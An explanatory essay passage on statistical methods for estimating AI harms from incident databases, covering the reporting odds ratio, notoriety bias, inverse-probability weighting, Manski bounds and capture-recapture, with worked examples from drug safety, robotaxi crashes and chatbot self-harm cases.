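Publicity can bring in more reports even when the product hasn't changed, an effect called *stimulated reporting*. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* (MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie, 2020) describes a case from New Zealand. In 2017 the government's drug-buying agency switched 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. Newspapers reported complaints about it in February and April 2018, and the country's most-watched television news programme ran four items between September and November.

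The national monitoring centre had been receiving six reports a month about the new version. The average rose to 25.5 a month during the newspaper coverage and 79.25 during the television coverage. Reports of some symptoms rose much more than reports of others.

| Monthly average | Before any coverage | After television coverage | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 6.00 | 79.25 | 13 |
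| Suicidal thoughts (mentioned on television) | 0.40 | 24.00 | 60 |
| Foggy brain (mentioned) | 0.20 | 8.33 | 42 |
| Dizziness (not mentioned) | 0.20 | 7.00 | 35 |
| Irritability (not mentioned) | 0.20 | 4.75 | 24 |
| Drug withdrawal syndrome (not mentioned) | 0.40 | 4.25 | 11 |

The multipliers for single symptoms are very imprecise because each starting figure is based on only one or two reports in five months. The overall surge is clear, though, and it ended quickly. Of the 341 reports between August 2018 and March 2019, 317 arrived in the four months that MacKrill and colleagues assigned to the television coverage. The other four months had 24 in total, which is six a month again.

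MacKrill and colleagues attribute the surge to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect side effects notice more symptoms and blame the drug for them. If they are right, some patients may have felt worse after watching the news. The surge would then reflect new suffering as well as more willingness to report it, and the reports don't show how much each contributed.

A larger surge followed a change to the inactive ingredients of the thyroid drug Levothyrox in France. According to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*, patients reported about 32,000 adverse effects in 2017, or 42% of all adverse drug events collected that year.

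### The reporting odds ratio

Suppose a database holds 200 reports about one product, 40 of which concern self-harm, and 1,000 reports about other products, 50 of which concern self-harm.

| | Self-harm | Other harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product | a = 40 | b = 160 | 200 |
| Other products | c = 50 | d = 950 | 1,000 |

The *reporting odds ratio* (ROR) compares the odds that a report concerns self-harm:

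ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = (40 / 160) / (50 / 950) = 4.75

This product has one self-harm report for every four other reports, while the other products have one for every 19. The odds that a report concerns self-harm are therefore 4.75 times as high for this product as for the others.

*Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (2025) gives the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval:

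exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)]

Here the interval runs from 3.0 to 7.4, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But the formula accounts only for chance, not for differences in who reports what.

*A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (2026) credits Rothman and colleagues with introducing the ratio to drug safety. It is one of several measures used in *disproportionality analysis*, a search for products and harms that appear together in reports more often than expected. In *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis*, Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues (2025) explain that the method's main purpose is to point experts to reports that deserve a closer look. They criticise the many recent studies that treat the result as evidence of cause and effect.

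### How exposure and under-reporting can cancel

The expected number of reports is still p × r × E, but r and p can now differ for each combination of product and harm. Let 1 be the product and 2 the others, and let S be self-harm and O other harms. With large enough numbers, the ratio approaches

ROR = {[r(1,S) / r(1,O)] / [r(2,S) / r(2,O)]} × {[p(1,S) × p(2,O)] / [p(1,O) × p(2,S)]}

Exposure cancels out because both kinds of report about a product come from the same uses of it. The r terms give the odds ratio for the incidents themselves, and the p terms give the distortion from reporting.

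Suppose each p is a product factor multiplied by a harm factor. For example, people might report everything about a famous brand twice as readily, and report self-harm twice as readily whatever the brand. Each factor then appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator of the part in p, so the factors cancel and that part equals 1. The invented incidents below would produce the 1,200 reports in the example.

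| | Incidents | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product, self-harm | 2,000 | 2% | 40 |
| The product, other harms | 16,000 | 1% | 160 |
| Other products, self-harm | 5,000 | 1% | 50 |
| Other products, other harms | 190,000 | 0.5% | 950 |

The odds ratio for the incidents is (2,000 / 16,000) / (5,000 / 190,000), which is also 4.75. The reports miss over 99% of incidents and over-represent both the product and self-harm, yet their odds ratio is correct.

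But the ROR of 4.75 correctly compares the mix of incidents, not their rates. Suppose people used the product 400 million times and the others 500 million times. The product then had 5 self-harm incidents per million uses, half the others' rate of 10. Its ROR was still high because the gap was larger for other incidents, at 40 per million uses against 380. The ROR equals the ratio of the self-harm rates only if other harms are equally common per use, and checking that would require rates that the databases lack.

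### Publicity about one product and one harm

The cancellation fails when something makes people more likely to report one particular harm from one particular product. If news coverage made them 4.75 times as likely to report self-harm involving this product, and changed nothing else, the reports would show an ROR of 4.75 even if the true odds ratio were 1. Like the ratio of s to q in the two-child problem, this distortion can't be determined from the reports alone.

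Fusaroli and colleagues call this *notoriety bias* and illustrate it with autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Up to 1998, VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of adverse event reports, contained one report linking the two. After a fraudulent paper claimed that the vaccine caused autism, there were 42 reports in 1999, when the method would have predicted 0.4. Reports of autism after other vaccines also became disproportionately common, although vaccines do not cause autism.

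The New Zealand case gives a rough estimate of how much a news story can change the ratio. Suicidal thoughts rose from about 6% of the side effects listed in reports to about 10%. If reports about other drugs stayed the same, the ROR for suicidal thoughts would have nearly doubled. The earlier share is based on only two reports, so the true shift could have been much smaller or larger.

Reports linking chatbots to suicide may well have the same bias. Mengesha and colleagues describe several high-profile stories from 2024 to 2026 about people, often teenagers, who killed themselves after confiding in a chatbot, and the lawsuits that followed. These stories give families a reason to look through a dead relative's chat history, and journalists a reason to call those families. Neither group has much reason to check whether a navigation app or a music recommender played a part. Although the harm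 is real, a high ROR for chatbots and self-harm would therefore be hard to interpret.

Comparing one chatbot only with other chatbots might help. If the stories made people equally alert to self-harm involving any chatbot, the publicity would raise reporting of self-harm by the same factor for every chatbot and cancel out of the comparison. It would not cancel out if the stories mostly named one brand, as lawsuits tend to.

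### Differences between users, and crowded databases

The mix of reports can also differ because different people use the products. VigiBase had 36 reports of stunted growth after polio vaccination, against an expected 11. But the vaccine mostly goes to small children, and doctors notice stunted growth mostly in small children too. Among children from 28 days to two years old, Fusaroli and colleagues found 34 reports against an expected 31, a difference that chance could explain. Similarly, a chatbot popular with depressed teenagers could have a high ROR for self-harm even if it helped most of them. Correcting for this would require records of users' ages and states of mind.

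Many reports about one product can hide a problem with another, which Fusaroli and colleagues call *masking*. Their example is rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue that statins are known to cause. Statins appear in 43% of VigiBase's reports of it, so other drugs are compared against a very high background. An excess of rhabdomyolysis reports for venlafaxine became visible only in 2010, but when the analysts removed the statin reports, it appeared in data from as early as 2003.

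The ROR in the example with 1,200 reports is just as easy to change. Adding 500 reports of self-harm involving a rival chatbot lowers the first product's ROR from 4.75 to 0.43. Self-harm now seems under-represented among the first product's reports, even though those reports are the same as before.

### Trying it on AI incidents

No one appears to have published a reporting odds ratio for AI incident records. The closest work is *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025), which proposes statistical tests for finding systemic harms in individual reports about AI and other systems. One test stays valid no matter how often an analyst checks the results as reports arrive. But it is designed for a stream of individual reports, and according to the paper, existing AI incident databases are often catalogues of one-off, large-scale events.

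The same arithmetic would work for AI incident databases. An analyst could, for instance, check whether records about companion chatbots involve children more often than records about general-purpose ones, without usage data. A high ratio could be a good reason to investigate. Drug regulators use it that way because they can then check other data. CDC follows up signals from VAERS in other systems, which CDC's *Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* describes as less affected by the limits of voluntary reporting. Following up a signal about AI would usually require a company's own logs.

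Products would be harder to define for AI than for drugs. A report to the FDA normally names a drug, and analysts can match brand names to a standard list. An AI record may name a company, an app, the model inside the app or, as in many misuse cases, none of these. If a companion app runs on another firm's model, the analyst has to decide which firm's product to count the incident under, and that decision can change every number in the table.

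AI products also change while keeping their names. A tablet of a given drug and dose stays much the same from year to year, apart from its inactive ingredients. But in 2025, OpenAI's grades for ChatGPT's replies to users at risk improved sharply within months. A single ratio for that year would combine different versions and describe none of them accurately. Splitting the records by version would be better, if they identified the version, but would leave fewer records in each group.

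The AIID has very few reports. The FDA receives about three times as many on an average day as the AIID has collected in its history. If the worked example had a tenth of the data (4 of 20 reports against 5 of 100), the ROR would still be 4.75, but its 95% confidence interval would run from 1.2 to 19.6. An analyst screening many products would also need a stricter standard than a 95% interval, since about one harmless product in 40 would have an interval entirely above 1 by chance. The rhabdomyolysis study counted a result as a signal only if the drug had more than 100 reports of the condition. The AIID had only six individual cases of chatbots and self-harm for 2025.

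Even that interval would be too narrow, because it assumes that reports arrive independently, and AI records don't. When a contributor follows up a theme, as someone may have done with the Flock cases, the new records all pair the same product with the same harm, and the ratio can't remove that kind of selection. A few weeks of one person's work could create a signal in a database of fewer than 1,700 incidents, though it would hardly matter in one of 40 million reports.

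## Correcting for the chance that an incident is reported

The reporting odds ratio needs no value for p because it assumes that differences in reporting cancel out. The alternative is to estimate p, or at least a range for it, and correct the records accordingly. In the two-child problem, someone who doesn't know q (the chance that a mixed family produces the report) can try to find its value, average over the possible values, or work out the range of answers they allow. Researchers can try all three approaches with p in incident data.

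### Weighting each record

If you know p, you can count each record as 1/p incidents, a method called *inverse-probability weighting*. An incident with a 1% chance of entering the database adds 100 to the total if it enters and nothing if it doesn't, so it adds 1 on average. The method recovers the true figures in the earlier example of two systems with equal exposure.

| | Records | Reporting probability | Weight | Estimated incidents | Typical error from chance |
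|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 10 | 1% | 100 | 1,000 | 315 |
| System B | 20 | 20% | 5 | 100 | 20 |

The estimates match the true numbers only because the example assumes that each system has its expected number of records. In a real year, chance would typically move the estimate for A by about 300 incidents, even if the analyst knew p exactly.

The weights also have to be right for each kind of incident. Suppose an analyst knew only that the database held 30 of the 1,100 incidents overall, or 2.7%. Weighting every record by about 37 would give the correct total but would assign 367 incidents to A and 733 to B, so B, the safer system, would still look more dangerous. Allmendinger and colleagues state that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. If so, a p measured for Tesla might be badly wrong for a start-up.

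Weighting also multiplies errors in the records. One unfounded allegation against system A adds 100 incidents to the estimate. For harmful chatbot conversations, where the rough estimate of p was 1.5 in a million, one duplicate record would add about 670,000. The result is also sensitive to errors in p. Six cases give an estimate of 4 million harmful conversations if p is 1.5 in a million, but 12 million if it is 0.5 in a million and 2.4 million if it is 2.5 in a million. For system B, an error of one in a million in p would not visibly change the estimate.

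If p is zero, weighting can't help. Suppose a system C wrongly refuses credit to 5,000 people, none of whom finds out. There is no record to weight, so the estimate for all three systems remains 1,100 when the true total is 6,100, and no one could detect the gap from the data.

A very small p is little better. If each of C's incidents had a one in 10,000 chance of becoming a record, the database would receive half a record on average. There is a 61% chance that it would receive none, making the estimate zero, a 30% chance that it would receive one, making the estimate 10,000, and a 9% chance that it would receive two or more, making the estimate at least 20,000. These estimates average 5,000, but no single year's data could give an estimate close to that.

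### Working out how cases get published

To choose weights, an analyst needs a model of how cases come to light. *Broman's Socks and the Nature of Scientific Reporting* (2014), a blog post, gives a small example of how easily such a model can leave something out. Karl Broman had tweeted that the first 11 socks he took out of his laundry were all different, and Rasmus Bååth used this to estimate how many socks Broman owned. But readers saw the tweet only because Broman found the result remarkable, and probably only because nobody he followed had recently tweeted something similar. The post adds that other laundry data will be harder to publish now that people have read about Broman's socks.

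The same problem probably arises with AI incidents. The five-hundredth lawyer to cite a case that a chatbot made up is much less newsworthy than the first. The reporting probability depends on what the press has already covered, so a single weight for each kind of incident would go out of date. It is also hard to list in advance everything that journalists might find remarkable. Grünwald and Halpern note that people may not know which possibilities to include in such a model until they have heard the report.

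Researchers have made more progress with scientific publishing, where journals prefer some results to others. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, propose two ways to estimate how the chance of publication depends on a study's result. One uses systematic replications, in which researchers repeat a whole set of published experiments, and the other uses meta-studies, which combine many studies of a question. They then use the estimated probabilities to correct published estimates for selection, and apply the method to replications in experimental economics and psychology.

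Correcting the published mix of results requires only relative probabilities, while estimating a base rate requires p itself. AI incidents also have no obvious equivalent of a replication, since nobody can rerun last year's conversations to see which ones go wrong.

Some kinds of selection also cannot be detected from the published data. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) considers researchers who estimate the true effect from their results and publish if it seems large enough. Their publications can look exactly like honest reporting from a world with different true effects. According to the paper, it is possible to set a lower bound on the share of studies affected by selective reporting, but not an upper bound on how much it has distorted the results. An incident database whose contributors submit only serious cases could likewise look like a complete record of a world in which AI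 incidents are rare but serious.

### Averaging over possible procedures

If nobody can find out q, one option is to treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If two-boy families always produce the report "at least one is a boy", as in the simpler formula, the overall chance of two boys is then 1/2. For a given q, the chance is 1/(1 + 2q), but the simple average of this over all values of q is (ln 3)/2, or about 0.55, which is the wrong average to use.

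Suppose two towns each have 400 two-child families. Fathers with one boy and one girl never mention the boy in the first town and always mention him in the second.

| | Fathers who report a boy | Of these, with two boys | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never mention the boy (q = 0) | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Always mention the boy (q = 1) | 300 | 100 | 1/3 |
| Both towns | 400 | 200 | 1/2 |

The simple average of 1 and 1/3 is 2/3, but three-quarters of the reports come from the town where q is 1. A stranger who hears the report should therefore think he is more likely to be in that town, so the report is evidence about q as well as about the family.

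The same reasoning works when q can take any value. The chance of the report is 1/4 + q/2, so averaging has to happen inside the fraction:

P(two boys | report) = (1/4) / (1/4 + mean of q / 2)

If q is uniform between 0 and 1, its mean is 1/2, so the answer is also 1/2. Hearing the report raises the expected value of q from 0.50 to about 0.58.

Statisticians have long studied what one can learn from data that somebody chose to report. Grünwald and Halpern trace the question of when that choice can be ignored to work on missing data and selectively reported data. They cite a 1976 paper by Rubin and a 1977 paper by Dawid and Dickey, *Likelihood and Bayesian Inference from Selectively Reported Data*. *Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference* (Jaeger, 2011) lists both papers among the sources of the various definitions of "missing at random" and "coarsened at random".

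Jaeger also gives a quick test that can show, without any probabilities, that coarsening at random fails. The test starts with a list, for each state of the world, of the observations it could produce. If everything on one list is also on another, longer list, the condition can't hold. It fails here because a harmless use of AI can produce only no record, while a harmful use can produce either a record or no record. Anyone estimating a base rate from a voluntary database therefore has to model the reporting in some way.

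Leaving reporting out of a model also involves an assumption about selection. *In Nonparametric and High-Dimensional Models, Bayesian Ignorability is an Informative Prior* (Linero, 2021) studies models with many variables and a lot of missing data. It shows that, for many problems, assuming that the cause of the gaps can be ignored amounts to being nearly certain in advance that there is almost no selection bias. An analyst who modelled incidents by country, language, company and harm, but not by how they came to light, could be making this assumption without realising it.

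### A range of values for the reporting probability

Averaging is less useful for incident data, because p may be uncertain by several powers of ten. Rearranging the equation for the expected number of records gives

log r = log(N / E) − log p

so if p is uncertain by a factor of 10,000, r is too.

The earlier example had 12 records from 10 million uses. If p lies between one in 100,000 and one in 10, with each power of ten in this range equally likely, the number of incidents is about 12/p, or anywhere from 120 to 1.2 million. Averaging doesn't resolve this uncertainty, because different averages give very different answers.

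| Method | Estimated incidents |
|---|---|
| Divide 12 by the mean of p (about 1.1%) | 1,100 |
| Divide 12 by the median of p (0.1%) | 12,000 |
| Take the mean of 12/p | 130,000 |

In the two-child problem, the report showed how to weight the values of q. Here, the count can change our view of p only if we already have a view of r. If we also treat each power of ten for r as equally likely, we learn nothing about p from the count. The median estimate is about 12,000 incidents, with a 95% range from about 150 to 950,000 even before allowing for chance. If we instead treat every value of r between 0 and 1 as equally likely, high rates become much more plausible, and the median estimate rises to about 600,000. The two medians differ by a factor of 50, although both assumptions seem to express ignorance. With a thousand times as many records and uses, the range in the first case would still span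 a factor of about 6,000.

Mengesha and colleagues average over uncertainty in harm and exposure by drawing random values for each, but they never need a value for p. They draw each value from a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and exclude values of harm below the number of cases already on record. They give no formula for the width of each distribution, so the analyst has to choose it by judgement.

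If experts can't narrow an estimate to within a factor of 100, Mengesha and colleagues make no estimate and treat this as a finding. The range for p in the example above spans a factor of 10,000, so the same rule would rule out any estimate based on it.

### Bounding the answer

The economist Charles Manski developed *partial identification* for cases where the data rule out some values of a quantity but don't determine it exactly. The analyst states an assumption and reports every value consistent with it and the data, instead of choosing a prior.

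With no assumption about p, 12 records from 10 million uses are consistent with any number of incidents from 12 to 10 million. If an analyst is confident that at least one incident in 1,000 becomes a record, then, leaving chance aside, there were at most 12,000 incidents, and the base rate lies between 1.2 and 1,200 per million uses. Only the upper end depends on the analyst's assumption, so a reader who would accept only that at least one in 10,000 becomes a record can multiply it by ten. If the analyst had instead averaged over a prior for p, the reader would find it much harder to see how the result depended on that prior.

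Even wide bounds on p can sometimes settle a comparison. Suppose we know only that p is between 0.5% and 2% for system A and between 10% and 40% for system B. Ten records then imply 500 to 2,000 incidents for A, and 20 records imply 50 to 200 for B, so A had between 2.5 and 40 times as many incidents. With so few records, chance widens this range to between about 1 and 90, which is only just enough to say that A is worse, even though B has twice as many records.

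An analyst who can't give numerical limits for p may still be able to say which incidents are more likely to be reported. Suppose a database has 90 records of severe incidents and 30 of mild ones, and severe incidents are at least as likely as mild ones to be recorded. Severe incidents then make up at most 75% of all incidents, recorded or not. Their share could be far lower, and the assumption doesn't help estimate how many incidents there were. Even this assumption could be wrong, since the studies of drug side effects found that serious reactions in hospitals were reported no more reliably than others.

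One can combine bounds with averaging. In *Robust Bayesian analysis of selection models*, Bayarri and Berger (1998) consider classes of possible selection functions and bound the conclusions that a Bayesian could reach. With incident data, one could specify a prior for r but only a broad class of possible reporting processes, and check whether the conclusion holds for all of them.

### The worst-case rule

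When a person needs a single probability rather than a range, *Robust Probability Updating* (van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2016) proposes choosing the one that does best in the worst case. The paper describes a game in which a quizmaster sees the outcome and picks a true message that makes the outcome as hard as possible to guess. The contestant sees only the message and gives a probability for each outcome.

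In one example, the quizmaster rolls a fair die and can say only "it is 1, 2, 3 or 4" or "it is 3, 4, 5 or 6". A contestant who hears the first message and just rules out 5 and 6 gives each remaining number a probability of 1/4. Under logarithmic scoring, the answer with the best worst-case score is 1/3 each for 1 and 2, and 1/6 each for 3 and 4. The probabilities for 3 and 4 are lower because the quizmaster could have sent the second message for those numbers instead.

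The two-child problem has the same structure if the possible reports are "at least one boy" and "at least one girl". After either report, the answer with the smallest worst-case error is a 1/2 chance that both children are of the sex mentioned. A listener who always says 1/2 has an average squared error of 0.25, and one who always says 1/3 has an average of about 0.28, however often fathers of mixed families mention the boy. If these fathers always mention the boy, 1/3 is right after "at least one boy". But "at least one girl" then means that both children are girls, and 1/3 is so far off that the listener still does worse overall than one who always says 1/2.

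Van Ommen and colleagues acknowledge that people who send messages rarely try to be as unhelpful as possible. A newspaper may want to sell copies, and a company may want to look good. The worst-case rule has the advantage of limiting the expected error without assuming anything about their motives.

But the rule needs the probability of each outcome before the message arrives, which is 1/6 for each face of a die and 1/4 for two boys in a two-child family. For harm from a use of an AI system, that probability is r, which is what we want to estimate. The rule could perhaps help with a narrower task, such as deciding which of several faults caused an incident when the record is ambiguous and engineers know how often each fault occurs.

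### A proposal for AI incident data

In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah ask how much more likely a failure is to cause harm when a system runs with less human oversight. They recognise that the AIID favours highly visible events, so they suggest using Manski's bounds to show how far this selection could explain an apparent effect of automation. The range of possible true effects would widen as the share of unreported incidents grew. The paper doesn't give a formula for the ends of the range or a value for the unreported share.

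They also suggest the *E-value*, a measure of how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to explain away an observed risk ratio, RR:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

If failures were three times as likely to cause harm in highly automated systems, E would be about 5.4. Another factor could account for the whole difference only if it were associated with both automation and harm, with a risk ratio of at least 5.4 for each. The danger of the task might be such a factor, if companies automate the most dangerous tasks first.

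An E-value of 5.4 could still give false reassurance about selective reporting. Suppose automation has no effect, but people are three times as likely to report a harmful failure of a highly automated system as any other failure. The records will then show an odds ratio of 3, so a threefold difference in reporting is enough to produce the result by itself.

Srivastava and Sah don't calculate bounds or E-values for any incident data, and leave all empirical testing to future work. They would want more than 500 incidents, including at least 75 from systems with little automation, and experts to code the level of automation in each. The AIID has no field for this. Such a study would describe the difference automation makes, not how often AI causes harm.

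### Measuring the reporting probability

All of these methods would work better with a measured value of p. The most direct way to get one is to find a nearly complete list of incidents of one kind, compiled without using the press or the database, and count how many the database contains. If no list is nearly complete, researchers can try to learn something about p from the overlap between incomplete lists.

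The crash reports that American regulators require are a good candidate. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) used 2,703 rows of these data from 2021 to July 2024, covering both driver-assistance systems and more automated vehicles. The 137 fields include the state where the crash happened, the vehicle's speed beforehand and what it hit, which would help match a crash to a news story. The files are public, according to the data statement in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares automated vehicles' crashes with those of human drivers.

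*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* points out that reports on the list may at first be incomplete or unverified, that several can describe the same crash, and that companies differ in how much they can find out about crashes. A robotaxi company monitors its own fleet, but a carmaker may never hear about a minor crash in a car it sold years ago. A researcher would therefore do better to start with robotaxis and leave out driver assistance.

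Nobody appears to have published such a match. The closest study is the comparison by Abraham and colleagues of the AIID with California's mandatory collision reports. Besides correlating the monthly counts, they used each source separately to assign every month to a phase of risk, such as "rapid expansion". The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have given 9.7%. (They put the overlap at 85 months, although the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.)

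This is good evidence that the AIID's monthly counts are a poor guide to collisions, but p can't be estimated from it because individual crashes weren't matched. A weak correlation also doesn't show that p was changing. Suppose collisions averaged 10 a month, with a standard deviation of 5, and each had the same 5% chance of entering the AIID. The correlation between the two monthly counts would be only about 0.34, because the AIID would have so few incidents in any month.

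To do the matching study, a researcher could take the robotaxi crashes from one year, merge reports of the same crash, and search the AIID for each one by date, place and company. Two people should search separately, since news stories often leave out details. The year should be at least two years in the past, because driverless-car incidents take an average of 170 days to reach the AIID and some take much longer. The invented results below show what the study might find.

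| Crashes | On the official list | Found in the AIID | Estimated p | 95% interval | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 10 | 8 | 80% | 44–97% | 1.25 |
| Other | 490 | 17 | 3.5% | 2.0–5.5% | 29 |
| All | 500 | 25 | 5% | 3.3–7.3% | 20 |

The researcher would also have to decide which crashes to include in the comparison. If another driver rear-ends a robotaxi waiting at a red light, the company may have to report the crash, but the AIID's editors would probably decide that the AI didn't help to cause it. Excluding such crashes gives the chance that a reported crash the AIID would accept actually enters it, which is closer to p as a measure of missed incidents than the chance for all reported crashes.

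Lists of court filings with citations invented by AI would allow a similar check. A judge's order about a fake citation is normally a public document even if no newspaper covers it. But such a list contains only the fakes that a judge or an opposing lawyer noticed, and matching any list against the AIID measures only the filters that apply after a case joins the list. If one fake in five were noticed, and the AIID had one in ten of those, p would be 2%, but the matching study would give 10%.

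The method also fails when p is very small. If none of 500 listed incidents appeared in the database, p could be anything from zero to about 0.6%, so each record could represent anywhere from about 170 incidents to millions. When p is 1.5 in a million, a researcher would need a list of about 670,000 harmful chatbot conversations to expect to find one in the AIID.

Anyone with a nearly complete list of incidents can count them without the database. A measured p is useful for incidents that have no such list, such as crashes in another country or collisions between delivery robots and pedestrians. This assumes that p is the same for those incidents, which it often won't be. The value of p may also change over time. If the AIID is missing a growing share of incidents, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests, weights based on crashes from 2024 would be too small for 2026.

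New laws will produce more official lists of incidents, but the public may not see them. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but doesn't require the authorities to combine or publish them. California's law on frontier AI, and a New York law that takes effect in 2027, cover only a few developers and the most serious events, and don't require public disclosure. A regulator could still compare its confidential list with the AIID and publish only the share of its incidents that also appear there, broken down by type of harm.

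## Estimating unreported incidents from overlapping databases

Two incomplete lists of incidents may still be useful when nobody has a near-complete one. Ecologists use a method called *capture-recapture* to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They make two catches and use the overlap to estimate roughly how many fish are in neither. The same method could in principle estimate how many AI incidents no database has recorded, without anyone having to know p.

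### From fish to incidents

Suppose someone catches 200 fish from a lake, tags them and puts them back. A week later she catches 100 fish, and 20 of them have tags. If tagged fish are as easy to catch as the others, about 20% of the fish in the lake have tags, so the lake has about 1,000 fish. This calculation is called the Lincoln-Petersen estimator, after C. G. J. Petersen, who tagged plaice in Denmark in the 1890s, and Frederick Lincoln, who in 1930 estimated the number of North American ducks from rings that hunters sent back.

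For incidents, let n1 and n2 be the numbers on two lists, m the number on both, and N the true total. If the lists include incidents independently, with probabilities p1 and p2, we expect n1 = p1 × N, n2 = p2 × N and m = p1 × p2 × N. The probabilities then cancel out:

N = n1 × n2 / m

This requires four assumptions:

- The population is closed, meaning that both lists draw on the same fixed set of incidents.
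- Someone can tell exactly which entries on the two lists describe the same incident.
- The lists are independent, so an incident's presence on one doesn't change its chance of being on the other.
- At least one list gives every incident the same chance of inclusion.

The last assumption matters even if neither database influences the other. Suppose two databases each independently record 80% of fatal crashes and 1% of medical transcription errors.

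| | Incidents | Database 1 | Database 2 | Both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 100 | 80 | 80 | 64 | 100 |
| Transcription errors | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Together | 10,100 | 180 | 180 | 65 | 498 |

The combined estimate is about 20 times too low because both databases favour crashes, so they overlap more than they would by chance. In general, the estimate is too low when both lists favour the same incidents and too high when they favour different ones. Estimating crashes and errors separately solves the problem here, but the estimate for errors depends on a single match. More than a third of the time, chance would leave no match, and the formula would divide by zero.

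### Incidents that never reach the news

Separate estimates can't help with incidents that have no chance of being on either list. Suppose that 400 of 10,000 incidents reach the news. One database has 300 of those, another has 200, and they share 150. The formula gives

300 × 200 / 150 = 400

The estimate of 400 covers only the newsworthy incidents and leaves out the other 9,600. If the databases were independent samples of all 10,000 incidents, they would share only about six. They actually share 25 times as many, so the estimate is 25 times too low. It would still be 400 if there had been a million incidents and the same 400 were newsworthy.

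If about 400 incidents reached the news, the databases, which together hold 350, missed about 50, and the larger one caught about three-quarters. Capture-recapture could therefore help measure the capture filter. But databases that depend on the news share the four filters that come before capture. In the earlier example of 100,000 transcription errors, only 450 got past disclosure, so comparing such databases could be expected to find at most 450.

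In the case study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues found six individual cases for 2025 in the AIID and three in AIM. They don't report how many cases appear in both. The formula gives a total of 6 if the databases share three cases, 9 if they share two and 18 if they share one. If they share none, a standard correction for small samples gives 27. All of these totals are far below the separate estimate of about 4 million harmful conversations.

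### Whether the databases are independent

No one appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate for AI incidents, and the AIID, AIM and AIAAIC would be poor lists for one. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes AIM and AIAAIC as indexing similar public reports by different methods. Mengesha and colleagues think the AIID and AIM probably draw on substantially overlapping sources.

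One database also submits incidents to another. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that AIAAIC had submitted 25 of the 657 incidents in the AIID by May 2024. AIAAIC listed 905 incidents at the time, presumably including those 25. If the databases otherwise had 100 incidents in common, the 25 extra matches would lower the estimated total from about 5,900 to 4,800. Individual contributors may also send the same story to both databases, but AIAAIC doesn't publish its contributors' details, so outsiders can't check.

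### Different definitions and imperfect matches

Differences in definition instead raise the estimate. Agarwal and Nene point out that some AIAAIC entries may not be incidents under other definitions, such as one about scientific journals that published papers with AI-generated introductions. An entry that the other database would reject adds to n1 but can't add to m. In the example with 400 newsworthy incidents, 100 such entries in the larger database would raise the estimate to 533.

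An analyst could remove the entries that either database would reject, but the estimate would then cover a narrower population. AIAAIC's definition limits that population further by covering only events that become public. The total that its list could help estimate therefore excludes incidents that nobody hears about.

The assumption of a closed population is the easiest to meet. A researcher can choose a past year and wait until late entries have mostly stopped arriving. Some errors would remain at the start and end of the year, since AIAAIC may date an entry only to the month or year.

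AI incidents are harder to match across databases than plane crashes, which are unusually easy to match because their date, registration mark, aircraft type and location together are nearly unique. AI incidents have nothing like a registration mark. Agarwal and Nene found only six fields that the AIID and AIAAIC had in common: an ID, title, description, date, deployer and developer.

The databases may also divide the same events into incidents differently. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) proposed that the AIID file repeated failures of one system as "variants" of a single incident. In its example, a checkpoint system misidentifies Palestinians, and each misidentification would be a variant. AIM might have a separate entry for each misidentification that made the news. It would then be unclear whether to count one match between the databases or several.

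Allmendinger and colleagues used a language model to group records from all three databases, and told it to keep records apart when unsure. They accepted some duplicates from missed matches to avoid erasing incidents through wrong ones. This suits a catalogue, but a missed match lowers m and so raises a capture-recapture estimate. If the model found only 100 of the 150 matches in the example above, the estimate would rise from 400 to 600.

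Duplicates within a database have a similar effect. Suppose all three individual AIM cases of chatbots and self-harm were also in the AIID. The cleaned lists would then give an estimated total of six. The uncleaned lists had 12 and 77 matching entries, so the same overlap of three would give an estimate of 308.

Shared sources make the estimate too low, while different definitions, missed matches and duplicates make it too high. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the estimate can't be treated as a minimum.

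### How much the databases overlap

No one seems to have published a count of the incidents that any two of the databases share. Researchers who combine the databases have had little reason to report one. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) pooled 9,705 entries (1,200 from the AIID, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from AIM) without removing any incidents that appeared in more than one database. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* credited each of its incidents involving children to a single database, so its three sets of incidents would show no overlap if treated as separate lists.

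Subtraction gives a very rough estimate of the overlap between the AIID and AIAAIC. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 2,872 separate incidents in the two databases combined. If AIAAIC had 1,478 incidents, as in the pooled data, and the AIID had between 1,460 (Mengesha and colleagues' count) and 1,697 (its highest incident number), the overlap would be between 66 and 303 incidents.

| AIID total | AIAAIC total | Implied overlap | Capture-recapture estimate |
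|---|---|---|---|
| 1,460 | 1,478 | 66 | 33,000 |
| 1,697 | 1,478 | 303 | 8,300 |

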